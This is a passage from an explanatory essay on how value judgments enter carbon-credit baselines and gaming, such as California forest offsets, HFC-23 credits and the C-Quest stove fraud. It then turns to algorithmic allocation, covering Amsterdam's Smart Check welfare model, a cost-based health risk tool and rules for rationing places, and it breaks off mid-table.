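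Defenders of the credits also argue that outside researchers miss local threats, such as a land dispute that only people there know about. If developers chose forests because of such threats, the control forests would be in less danger than the project forests, and the savings would look too small. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to justify the claims, and compared it with accessibility, the strongest factor they could measure. Five of the 23 projects had claimed no more than the estimate. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would raise that number to ten, one twice as strong to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. The conclusion that most projects overclaimed therefore holds only if there is no hidden factor twice as strong as accessibility. That assumption seems reasonable, since nobody has identified such a factor, but it is unproven.

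The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because West co-wrote three of them and Guizar-Coutiño two. Even so, they use different maps, matching methods and samples, and they agree that projects claimed too much. Whether projects claimed four times too much or sixteen is much less certain.

### Which mistake is worse?

These disputes are all about what would have happened, so better data could narrow them. But registries have to issue or refuse credits while doubt remains.

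Suppose the evidence for the 10,000-hectare forest allows any baseline from 1% to 5%, and the true figure, which nobody knows, is 3%. The real saving is then (300 − 80) × 400 = 88,000 tonnes. A 5% baseline yields 168,000 credits, of which 80,000 are false. A 1% baseline yields 8,000 credits and leaves 80,000 tonnes of real savings unpaid. The two errors are the same size, so choosing between them means deciding which harm matters more, as with the problem of inductive risk.

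Someone worried about the climate will usually want the low baseline, because each false credit used as an offset allows an extra tonne of emissions. But people worried about forests may point out that guards stop working if they aren't paid. Swinfield and colleagues cite an estimate that forest conservation is underfunded by $216 billion a year.

The UN has chosen to set baselines cautiously. Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a new UN market in carbon credits, and the rules for its baselines are in *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a standard from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) that has been in force since May 2025. The standard requires *conservativeness*, meaning data and assumptions that don't overestimate baseline emissions. The baseline must also be below a cautious estimate of business as usual.

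Suppose a landfill site starts to burn off its methane, and one of the approved methods gives it a baseline of 100,000 tonnes. A downward adjustment, for which 5% is an invented figure, reduces this to 95,000. The developer then makes a separate, cautious estimate of business as usual. The 95,000 stands if that estimate is 97,000, but if it is 92,000, the baseline has to fall below 92,000. With a baseline of 95,000 and actual emissions of 60,000, the site earns 35,000 credits instead of 40,000. Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) quotes the rule that the adjustment must grow each year by at least 1% of baseline emissions in the starting year. After five more years, the site would earn about 30,000 credits.

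Before the rules were adopted, the campaign group Carbon Market Watch objected in *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025) that the 1% seemed modest and that its basis was unclear. Any percentage would need a judgment about how fast to tighten the rules. The standard is open and can treat every landfill alike, but it is deliberately slanted. It would therefore fail the accountants' definition of neutrality, which rules out bias intended to produce a particular result. There are good reasons for the slant, since errors under the old rules mostly ran the other way.

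### Emissions that nobody could afford to make

A cautious estimate of what would have happened can be unfair to people who emit little because they are poor. Suppose a solar grid supplies 1,000 villagers with 250 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity each per year. Without it, they would have used 50 kWh each from diesel generators, which emit 0.8 kg of CO2 per kWh. The grid therefore saves 1,000 × 50 × 0.8 kg = 40 tonnes of CO2 a year. A richer village of the same size that already used 250 kWh of diesel power per person would save 200 tonnes with the same grid and earn five times as many credits.

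The UNFCCC's *Addressing suppressed demand in mechanism methodologies*, in force since August 2025, covers people who can't meet basic needs because of barriers such as low income or missing infrastructure. A project that serves them may use the emissions it would take to meet those needs as its baseline, up to 250 kWh of household electricity per person per year and 2.1 gigajoules of heat for cooking and warmth. This baseline doesn't have to be below business as usual. The poor village would then earn credits for 200 tonnes, before the downward adjustment.

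The baseline estimates what the villagers would have emitted if they had been able to live decently. It can't be defended as a forecast that poor villages will get richer and buy generators, because the standard applies only where the barriers are likely to last for the whole crediting period. Developers therefore have to show that the villagers would not have made these emissions.

That is a judgment about fairness, and there is a strong case for it, since climate money would otherwise flow to places that already pollute. But if an airline buys the 200 credits and emits 200 tonnes, 160 of those tonnes have no matching cut anywhere. The UN could have avoided this by paying for the solar grid from a development budget, but someone would have had to provide that money.

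### Should past clearing earn more?

Two more 10,000-hectare forests raise a different question of fairness. The owners of one have cleared 3% a year, while the owners of the other have always been careful and cleared only 0.1%. Both now stop clearing. If savings are measured against each forest's own history, the first owners earn 120,000 credits a year and the careful owners earn 4,000.

Baselines based on past clearing are accurate if the past is a good guide to the future. In that case, paying owners who have cleared heavily changes what happens to their forests, while paying neighbours who have cleared little has almost no effect. But the careful owners can fairly complain that they lose out because they behaved well, and others may notice that they can earn more by clearing more before they join.

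The Article 6.4 standard allows three starting points for a baseline: the best available technology, an ambitious benchmark based on the best performers, or existing or historical emissions. Suppose one cement works emits 1.0 tonne of CO2 per tonne of cement and another emits 0.6, and each cuts its emissions by 0.2. Measured against their own history, both earn about 0.2 credits per tonne of cement. Against a benchmark of 0.7, the first works earns nothing, because it still emits 0.8, and the second would earn 0.3. But if the second works' business-as-usual emissions are 0.6, its baseline must be below that, so it earns slightly less than 0.2. A benchmark can therefore prevent a works from earning credits just because its past emissions were high, but the business-as-usual rule limits the credits it can earn for having had low ones.

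The standard leaves the choice of starting point to whoever proposes a methodology for a type of project. The proposer justifies the choice and the UN's Supervisory Body approves or rejects the methodology, so fairness is judged one type of project at a time. According to Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body*, the first methodology the body adopted was for landfill gas. Second versions of the standards on baselines and on suppressed demand were in draft in 2026.

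### Abandon offsets or repair them?

Joseph Romm, Stephen Lezak and Amna Alshamsi reviewed 25 years of evidence and concluded that most offsets should be abandoned, as summarised in the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025). They call the problems "intractable": savings that would have happened anyway, leakage, forests that burn down later, double counting, and rules that sellers can exploit. They would keep only credits for permanently removing CO2 from the air and storing it. In their view, Article 6 merely restates principles that the market has long ignored.

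Swinfield and colleagues want to keep the forest market but issue far fewer credits. Newer methods already use the average clearing rate of a whole region, calculated by independent analysts, so developers no longer pick their own reference areas. But these methods still rely on forecasts, and actual clearing has differed from the forecasts by as much as 100%. Swinfield and colleagues would instead measure unprotected forests after the fact and issue credits only then. Credits would have to cost much more. A project that sold 110,000 credits at $5 and could now sell only 10,000 would need $55 each to raise the same amount. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* quotes Julia Jones, a co-author, saying that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

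Both camps accept that sellers have claimed far too much. They disagree partly about whether better rules can hold when developers and certifiers both earn more from issuing more credits. The record so far supports Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi. But avoided-deforestation schemes have not yet tried crediting after the fact, so the record doesn't show whether that would work. It would not end the arguments over baselines, since West and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no single after-the-fact method is definitive. The camps also disagree about values, because ending the market risks losing forests that it would have paid to protect, while keeping it risks more emissions justified by false credits.

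Romm and colleagues suggest a way to reduce both risks, and 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* recommends something similar. A company would pay for forest protection as a *contribution* and would not subtract the tonnes from its own emissions. An inflated baseline would then waste some of the company's money, but the company couldn't use the payment to justify extra pollution, so registries could be less strict with forest projects. Finding buyers is difficult, because many companies have paid for credits in order to call themselves carbon neutral.

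## What happens when people are paid by the number?

Carbon credits are worth money, so a seller gains from raising the number of credits whether or not emissions fall. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Statistical relationships that had helped officials understand the money supply broke down once officials tried to use them to control it. People now call the general point Goodhart's law and usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

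A measure works badly as a target when people have an easier way to raise it than doing what it is supposed to track. If a town pays a contractor for each streetlight repair, the contractor earns more by fitting bulbs that fail quickly. If it pays for every night that a streetlight works, about the only way to earn more is to keep the lights working.

People paid by the number can raise it without recording anything false, either by selection or by manipulation. Selection means choosing the cases that the rule already favours. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start counting housework and credit 30 minutes for cleaning any room. Chloe can always pick the tiny bathroom, which takes her ten. Manipulation means changing one's behaviour to move the figure. If they log actual hours instead, Ben can switch to stews that take all afternoon.

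### Forests that were already above average

California makes large polluters hand in a permit for each tonne they emit, but lets them use offset credits instead for up to 4% of their emissions from 2021 to 2025 and up to 6% from 2026 to 2030. Most of the credits come from owners of working forests who promise to keep more carbon in their trees than they otherwise would.

To set the baseline, each owner forecasts how they would manage the forest over the next 100 years without credits. The forecast's 100-year average carbon has to stay at or above "common practice", a public figure for the average carbon in forests of a similar type across the region, so owners can't claim that they would have razed the forest. The owner then gets credits upfront for the difference between the carbon in the trees now and the forecast average.

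Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* that 89% of the forecasts came within 5% of common practice, the regional average. Nearly all owners had forecast the heaviest logging the rules allowed, so that average largely determined how many credits they got.

The Southern Cascades region has more of these projects than any other. It has a wet western strip, where mixed conifer forest holds an average of 150.5 tonnes of CO2 per acre, and two drier areas that average 120.6 and 100.6. The baseline for the whole region, called common practice, is 121.8. An ordinary forest in the wet strip is 28.7 tonnes per acre above that baseline before its owner does anything, so 10,000 acres of it could earn 287,000 credits, before deductions. Those credits are worth about $3.9 million at the price Badgley and colleagues used,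 $13.67. Their map shows the region's projects clustered in the wet strip.

The errors would not cancel out even if owners joined at random, because the owner of a forest below the average gets no upfront credits but doesn't owe any.

To estimate the total error, Badgley and colleagues took each project's details from public documents and checked that they could reproduce the credits it had received. They then replaced the regional average with the average for federal survey plots of the same forest type in the same region, using an algorithm to assign each project a type based on its mix of tree species. They recalculated the credits, assuming that owners would again forecast the heaviest logging allowed. Of the 102.1 million credits they could check, they estimated that 30.0 million, or 29.4%, were excess (90% confidence interval: 20.5 million to 38.6 million).

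One project in New Mexico received 4.4 million upfront credits. Its forest was mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules let it enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the common practice figure was zero. It held less carbon than the average for similar forests, so it would have earned no upfront credits if it had been compared with them.

### The regulator's reply

The California Air Resources Board, which runs the programme, rejected the study. In *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), the board called the study "a comparison against an alternative method" rather than an evaluation. It objected that the researchers had looked only at common practice and ignored the legal and financial limits on logging, and that the uncertainty in their averages was unknown.

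The objection about uncertainty is weak, since the study gives a confidence interval for every project. The objection about legal and financial limits would be strong if those limits had held many forecasts well above common practice, but 89% of the forecasts were almost equal to it. The researchers also made an assumption that favoured the programme, which was that every owner would have logged without the credits, as ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations* explains. Other researchers have tested that assumption. Probst and colleagues relied on two such tests, covering 106 projects under California's rules, when they found no significant saving from improved forest management. One test looked only at the first five years of projects that make a 100-year promise.

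The board is right that the researchers' average is also a convention. The researchers classed a few coastal forests as tanoak, which averages 173.7 tonnes an acre, while the board had compared them with redwood and Douglas fir at 205.15. By the researchers' average, these projects had earned too few credits. But tanoak may dominate there partly because loggers took the valuable conifers, which Badgley and colleagues expect to grow back. If so, a baseline based on today's trees would reward owners for past logging.

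The board said in 2021 that it expected to update the rules after 2022. In slides for a Climate Center webinar in August, Mason (2026) still complained of a decade without a scientific update. A state law, SB 840, requires the board to report on offsets to the legislature by 31 December 2026 and to update its offset rules by the start of 2029. In the meantime, the California Air Resources Board (2025) has told the independent firms that verify projects to recheck baselines, including common practice, at the second full verification. Washington State, which had copied California's forest rules, amended its version in June 2026 to better fit its own forests, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Chapter 173-446 WAC*.

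### Making more waste in order to destroy it

California's forest owners only had to choose which land to enrol, whereas some chemical factories in the UN's Clean Development Mechanism could change the quantity that the scheme measured.

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas that traps a lot of heat. A factory could earn credits by burning the HFC-23 instead of releasing it. The baseline assumed that without the credits the factory would have made the same gas and let it escape.

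Making a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces about 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. The scheme counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of CO2, so burning the waste from one tonne of refrigerant earned 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits. If, to use invented prices, a credit sells for $10 and a tonne of refrigerant for $1,500, the credits bring in $3,510, more than twice as much as the refrigerant. At that refrigerant price, the credits bring in more than the refrigerant whenever they sell for more than about $4.27 each.

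Burning the gas is cheap by comparison. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) put the profits from credits at up to five times those from selling the refrigerant. If a tonne of refrigerant costs $1,200 to make, a factory that couldn't sell it would still be $2,310 ahead, before paying to burn the HFC-23.

Such an extra tonne of HCFC-22 harms the climate. Burning the HFC-23 that comes with it saves nothing, because that HFC-23 would not otherwise have existed, yet whoever buys the 351 credits may emit 351 tonnes of CO2. HCFC-22 is also a greenhouse gas, which Carbon Market Watch counts as 1,810 times as potent as CO2. If all the extra refrigerant eventually leaks, the total damage is equivalent to 2,161 tonnes of CO2.

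The UN had foreseen some of this, so it gave credits only for refrigerant up to a factory's past output, and only for HFC-23 up to 3% of that refrigerant. But a factory below either limit could earn more by moving up to it. For example, a factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year could raise its credits from 1,755,000 to 3,510,000 by letting its HFC-23 rate rise from 1.5% to 3%.

Factories seem to have adjusted their production to earn credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, reported that refrigerant output at several plants matched the amount eligible for credits each year, though it had been lower or more variable before the credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that two plants generated less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. Either pattern could have an innocent explanation at one factory in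 one year, but ordinary demand for refrigerant is unlikely to match a UN limit year after year.

In 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found stronger evidence in Russia, where factories earned credits under a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. Every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another industrial gas, increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more could earn credits.

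The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the method. But according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a UN panel confirmed that the method had major loopholes, the scheme's board suspended it in 2010, and the panel presented a new version the next year. The European Union barred polluters from using HFC-23 credits in its carbon market from May 2013.

Schneider proposed a much stricter benchmark for the HFC-23 that a factory could claim to have avoided. A 1% benchmark, for example, would cut the credits from 351 to 117 per tonne of refrigerant. At $10 each, the credits would bring in $1,170, less than the $1,200 it costs to make the tonne, so nobody would make refrigerant only for the credits.

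The HFC-23 credits still did better than any other type that Probst and colleagues reviewed, so this doesn't mean they were mostly worthless. A factory that burned more HFC-23 than it could claim got nothing for the excess, so some real savings went uncredited. Some economists think these uncredited savings were nearly as large as the false ones the scheme credited. If so, the world's total emissions came out about right, though the scheme still paid some factories to make waste.

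### Fraud

The forest owners and the refrigerant factories could follow the rules and report true figures, whereas fraud puts false data into the formula. The largest criminal case so far in the voluntary carbon market concerns C-Quest Capital, an American company that gave efficient cooking stoves to households in Africa and Southeast Asia. It earned credits based on how much fuel the stoves saved and how many were in use, and it estimated both from surveys.

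In October 2024 American prosecutors charged C-Quest's former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its former head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud. According to *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed about half the expected savings. Prosecutors allege that Newcombe wrote that this was "a disaster for us", that Goswami replied that the only option left was to "revise" the results, and that the company sent altered data to the registry that issued its credits. Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to cooperate.

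C-Quest staff are also said to have repaired or rebuilt broken stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working. Suppose a company has handed out 100,000 stoves and surveys 200 of them. If 120 work, it can claim credits for 60,000 stoves. If its staff first repair 60 of the broken ones, 180 work and it can claim credits for 90,000. The 180 stoves do work when the company counts them, but the company is falsely claiming that the 200 it surveyed represent the other 99,800.

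C-Quest reported the misconduct itself and agreed to cancel credits, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Keating reported the registry's response in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*. In December 2024 a judge delayed the trial because Newcombe was being treated for cancer, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). C-Quest filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and a new company, Bridge Carbon, took over 1.5 million of its stoves and plans to keep earning credits from them. Newcombe denies the allegations, according to *C-Quest files for bankruptcy* on reddmonitor, a blog critical of the carbon market.

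Stove projects can claim too much without fraud. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that critics think the stove project may be over-credited. They doubt its figures because auditors worked remotely and can check little in a war zone. The UN will review their concerns in February 2027.

### Does publishing a rule make it easier to game?

Open records help more against fraud than against gaming. If a company reports 180 working stoves, someone can visit the villages and count them. But an inspector who visited a forest in the wet part of the Southern Cascades would find the carbon its owner reported.

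Openness can also make gaming easier. A developer who knows that common practice is 121.8 tonnes an acre can look for forests that hold 150, and a factory manager who knows the limit on eligible refrigerant can produce exactly that much. This is a problem for the idea that an open computation is neutral, because publishing the rule can change the events it measures.

Nobody has compared California's programme with an identical one that kept its averages secret, so the size of the effect is unknown. ProPublica points out that the researchers didn't study anyone's intentions, and that an owner may gain from a flaw in the rules without knowing about it.

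Some agencies keep their rules secret for this reason. The American tax authority doesn't publish the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. For carbon credits, though, secrecy would probably do more harm than good. Officials, consultants and former staff would still know the rule, and sellers could work much of it out by applying often and comparing the results. Verra, the registry that issued C-Quest's credits, says Newcombe sat on its board until the end of 2023. Verra's methods are public, so other developers could read them too. If they had been secret, any developer on the board would have had an advantage hidden from its rivals.

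Secrecy also hides mistakes. Anyone who enrolled a forest in that part of New Mexico would soon have learned that its baseline was zero, and would have had no reason to complain. Outsiders found the mistake because California publishes its averages and project reports. Critics of the HFC-23 projects likewise used the factories' own monitoring data.

A registry can publish its rule and still withhold the facts that a seller could exploit. It could announce that an independent surveyor will check 200 stoves without saying which ones. It could also credit forests after the fact, as Swinfield and colleagues propose, because nobody can know in advance how much of the comparison forests will be lost. That wouldn't stop owners from choosing forests in less danger than the comparison group, but it would make the choice much riskier. Once it has issued the credits, the registry can publish everything.

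### Gaming or improvement?

Whether Chloe is gaming the housework list depends on its purpose. She is if the three friends want to share an unpleasant job fairly, but she has done nothing wrong if they want every room cleaned and don't care who spends how long on it. "Thirty minutes per room" is compatible with either purpose.

The same is true of an owner in the wet part of the Southern Cascades who earns 28.7 credits an acre (150.5 − 121.8). If the credits are supposed to pay for carbon storage that would not have happened otherwise, and the owner never planned to log, the credits are false. But upfront credits also encourage people to protect forests that are unusually rich in carbon, and someone who thinks owners deserve a reward for having kept such forests standing may find the same payment fair.

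A defender of neutrality can answer that the purpose is often written down. California law, for example, says offsets must be additional to any reduction "that would otherwise occur". Whether a forest meets that requirement is an empirical question, and Badgley and colleagues' evidence bears directly on it. This is a good answer, but the legislature set the purpose, and nobody could work it out from the formula.

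In its letter to ProPublica, the Air Resources Board came close to defining the program's purpose by its formula. "Any increase above that baseline is additional and creditable," it wrote, adding that courts had upheld its definition. Taken literally, this means that a project that follows the rules can never receive too many credits, and that gaming is impossible. The board probably meant something weaker, since it also defends the baseline as a cautious estimate of what would have happened without the project, and an estimate can be wrong.

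California's lawmakers also want more from offsets than carbon savings, so at least half of the credits that a polluter uses must come from projects with direct environmental benefits in the state. Mason objects that most of the credits still come from elsewhere, and that managing land only for carbon makes forests less resilient to fire. Suppose an owner stops thinning a forest and it gains ten tonnes an acre. The account records an improvement, but a neighbour who worries about wildfire might reasonably think the forest is now worse.

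## Where do value judgments enter an AI system that allocates resources?

Officials wrote California's offset formula, so anyone who reads it can see what they chose. With a trained model, people decide what it should predict, which cases it is trained on, which mistakes matter most and what happens to someone with a high score. These choices can be easy to miss because training derives most of the model's rule from past cases.

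Amsterdam made these decisions unusually openly when it built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications that seemed to need investigating. The model allocated a burden, because investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them.

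When journalists asked for records, Amsterdam gave them several versions of its welfare fraud model. The city also ran their tests on personal data that privacy law stopped it from sharing. The journalists reported the results in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the methods.

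### From purpose to cut-off

| Step | What Amsterdam chose | Something else it could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find incorrect applications | Find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied |
| Target variable | Whether an application is "investigation-worthy" | How much money is at stake |
| Training data | 3,400 past investigations | A random sample of applications |
| Error costs | Concentrate on the harm of wrongful investigations | Concentrate on mistakes that later leave people in debt |
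| Fairness measure | Wrongly flag the same share of every group | Make flags equally reliable for every group |
| Ranking rule | Score everyone on one scale | Pick some applications by lottery |
| Cut-off | Flag every score above 0.56 | Flag a fixed number of applications |

Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. The city used a type of model that lets people trace a score back to the inputs. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

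Because the model learned from past investigations, it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. If they had wrongly found fault with migrants' applications more often than with other people's, the model would treat similarity to those migrants as a sign of a bad application. The city also admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" in different ways.

The choice of cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in Rudner's comparison of drugs and belt buckles. Suppose a score *p* is the true probability that an application contains a serious mistake. Then the city should investigate if

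*p* × (harm of missing a mistake) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of a wrongful investigation)

If a wrongful investigation and a missed mistake are equally bad, the cut-off should be 0.5. A cut-off of 0.56 fits the judgment that a wrongful investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed mistake (0.56 ÷ 0.44), and a cut-off of 0.8 fits the judgment that it is four times as bad. The city may not have reasoned this way, but anyone defending 0.56 will need to defend a ratio of this kind.

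Smart Check's scores weren't true probabilities, though, because more than half of the cases it learned from merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applications merit investigation, and that the inputs are equally informative in both. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 1.27 in the training data but 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096 among real applications, a probability of about 9%. A cut-off that looks cautious would therefore flag many people who had done nothing wrong.

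### Fair by which measure?

Before the city used Smart Check on anyone, it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

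Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the group's blameless people does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
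| False discovery rate | What share of the group's flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data were investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. That difference may partly reflect how investigators had treated the two groups.

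When the true rates differ between groups, an imperfect model usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group X have made a serious mistake, and 20 of the 100 in group Y. In each group, a model flags 75% of the people who made a mistake and 25% of those who didn't. It therefore meets equalised odds, which *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines as equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. But 18% of its flags in group X are wrong (10 of 55), compared with 57% in group Y (20 of 35).

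The measures are linked by an identity, in which *b* is the share of the group that has made a mistake:

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × share of mistakes caught

If *b* differs between two groups, the other three quantities can't all be equal between the groups unless the model makes no wrong flags or catches nothing. A more accurate model could reduce several of the gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The warning is fair, though, for anyone who adjusts a model without making it more accurate.

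Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of the harm of wrongful investigations. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. Someone could reasonably reply that a flag should be equally likely to be correct whoever receives it, and no test of the model would show which view is right.

### The correction and the pilot

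To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications from people with a non-Western nationality, those that warranted investigation counted for less and sound ones counted for more. For people with a Western nationality, the city did the opposite. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

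The correction also substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate and the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and people without children. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in which the model's flags had real consequences. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a flag. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones.

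The people the plan was supposed to benefit had objected long before. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and stop using age. But in March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

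Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. That seems a bit unfair. The Dutch state had recently, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government had resigned over it. The council was also questioning whether the purpose justified the intrusion, which the city couldn't answer by reweighting the data.

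In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. De Koning conceded that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, though he and others wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

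*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, now marks the tool as out of use. But the entry still includes the city's claim that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. Someone who read only the register wouldn't know that the pilot gave good reason to doubt this claim.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

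Amsterdam never tested a different target variable on the same people, but researchers in the United States did so with a tool that many hospitals were already using.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the scores, later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

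The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The software didn't use race, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

This happened because the software predicted how much a patient would cost, which it did about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the software gave the same score to a Black patient and a healthier White patient. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several possible causes of the spending gap, including poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

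To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, each to predict something different. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Target variable | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
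| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on. The study's better-known figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill.

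Cost is a worse guide to illness for Black patients than for White ones. That is a fact, but deciding whether places in the programmes should go to the sickest patients or the most expensive ones is a value judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because the programmes exist partly to save money. But a hospital that says it is helping the patients with the greatest needs can't defend the choice that way.

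The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, 48,772 more in total. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version, and the researchers hoped that other companies would follow. Most of these tools are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell how many have.

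*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity, which could identify the least biased of the three targets using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available, but someone still has to propose the targets. Allegheny County's housing tool predicts emergency room visits, among other outcomes, rather than cost, so a homeless person who is ill and stays away from hospital looks less needy than one who goes.

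### Strict ranking or weighted shares?

Smart Check could flag any number of people, but a care programme or a housing service has limited places, so it needs a rule for allocating them by score. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common rules. Both sort people into groups and give everyone within a group the same chance of a place.

Under *strict ranking*, the highest group gets places until everyone in it has one, then the next group does, and so on. If there are *B* places, *n* people in a group and *A* people in all the groups above it, each member's chance is

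- 1, if *A* + *n* ≤ *B*
- (*B* − *A*)/*n*, if the places run out within the group
- 0, if *A* ≥ *B*

Under *weighted shares*, each group gets a fixed fraction of the places. If there are *B* places and a group has *n* members and weight *w*, each member's chance of getting a place is *wB*/(*nW*), capped at 1, where *W* is the sum of all the groups' weights.

Suppose 100 people want 30 places:

| Group | People | Chance under strict ranking | Weight | Places | Chance under weighted shares |
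|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 20 | 1 | 50% | 15 | 0.75 |
| Medium need | 30 | 1/3 | 30% | 9 | 0.3 |
| Low need | 50 | 0 | 20% | 6 | 0.12 |

Strict ranking protects everyone in high need but gives the low-need group no chance of a place. Weighted shares leave five people in high need without a place so that six in low need can have one. Knowing everyone's needs perfectly wouldn't be enough to determine which is better.

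The rules also differ in who loses out when demand grows. If five more high-need people turn up, strict ranking still gives all 25 of them a place, but the medium-need group's chance falls from 1/3 to 1/6. With weighted shares, the high-need group's chance falls from 0.75 to 0.6 and nobody else's changes.

Moon and Guha focus mostly on how the rules affect people who are spread unevenly across the need groups. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants are women, with 15 in high need, 15 in medium and 20 in low. Of the 50 men, 5 are in high need, 15 in medium and 30 in low. Neither rule uses applicants' sex.

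| Rule | Places | Women who get one | Men who get one | Gap in points | Ratio |
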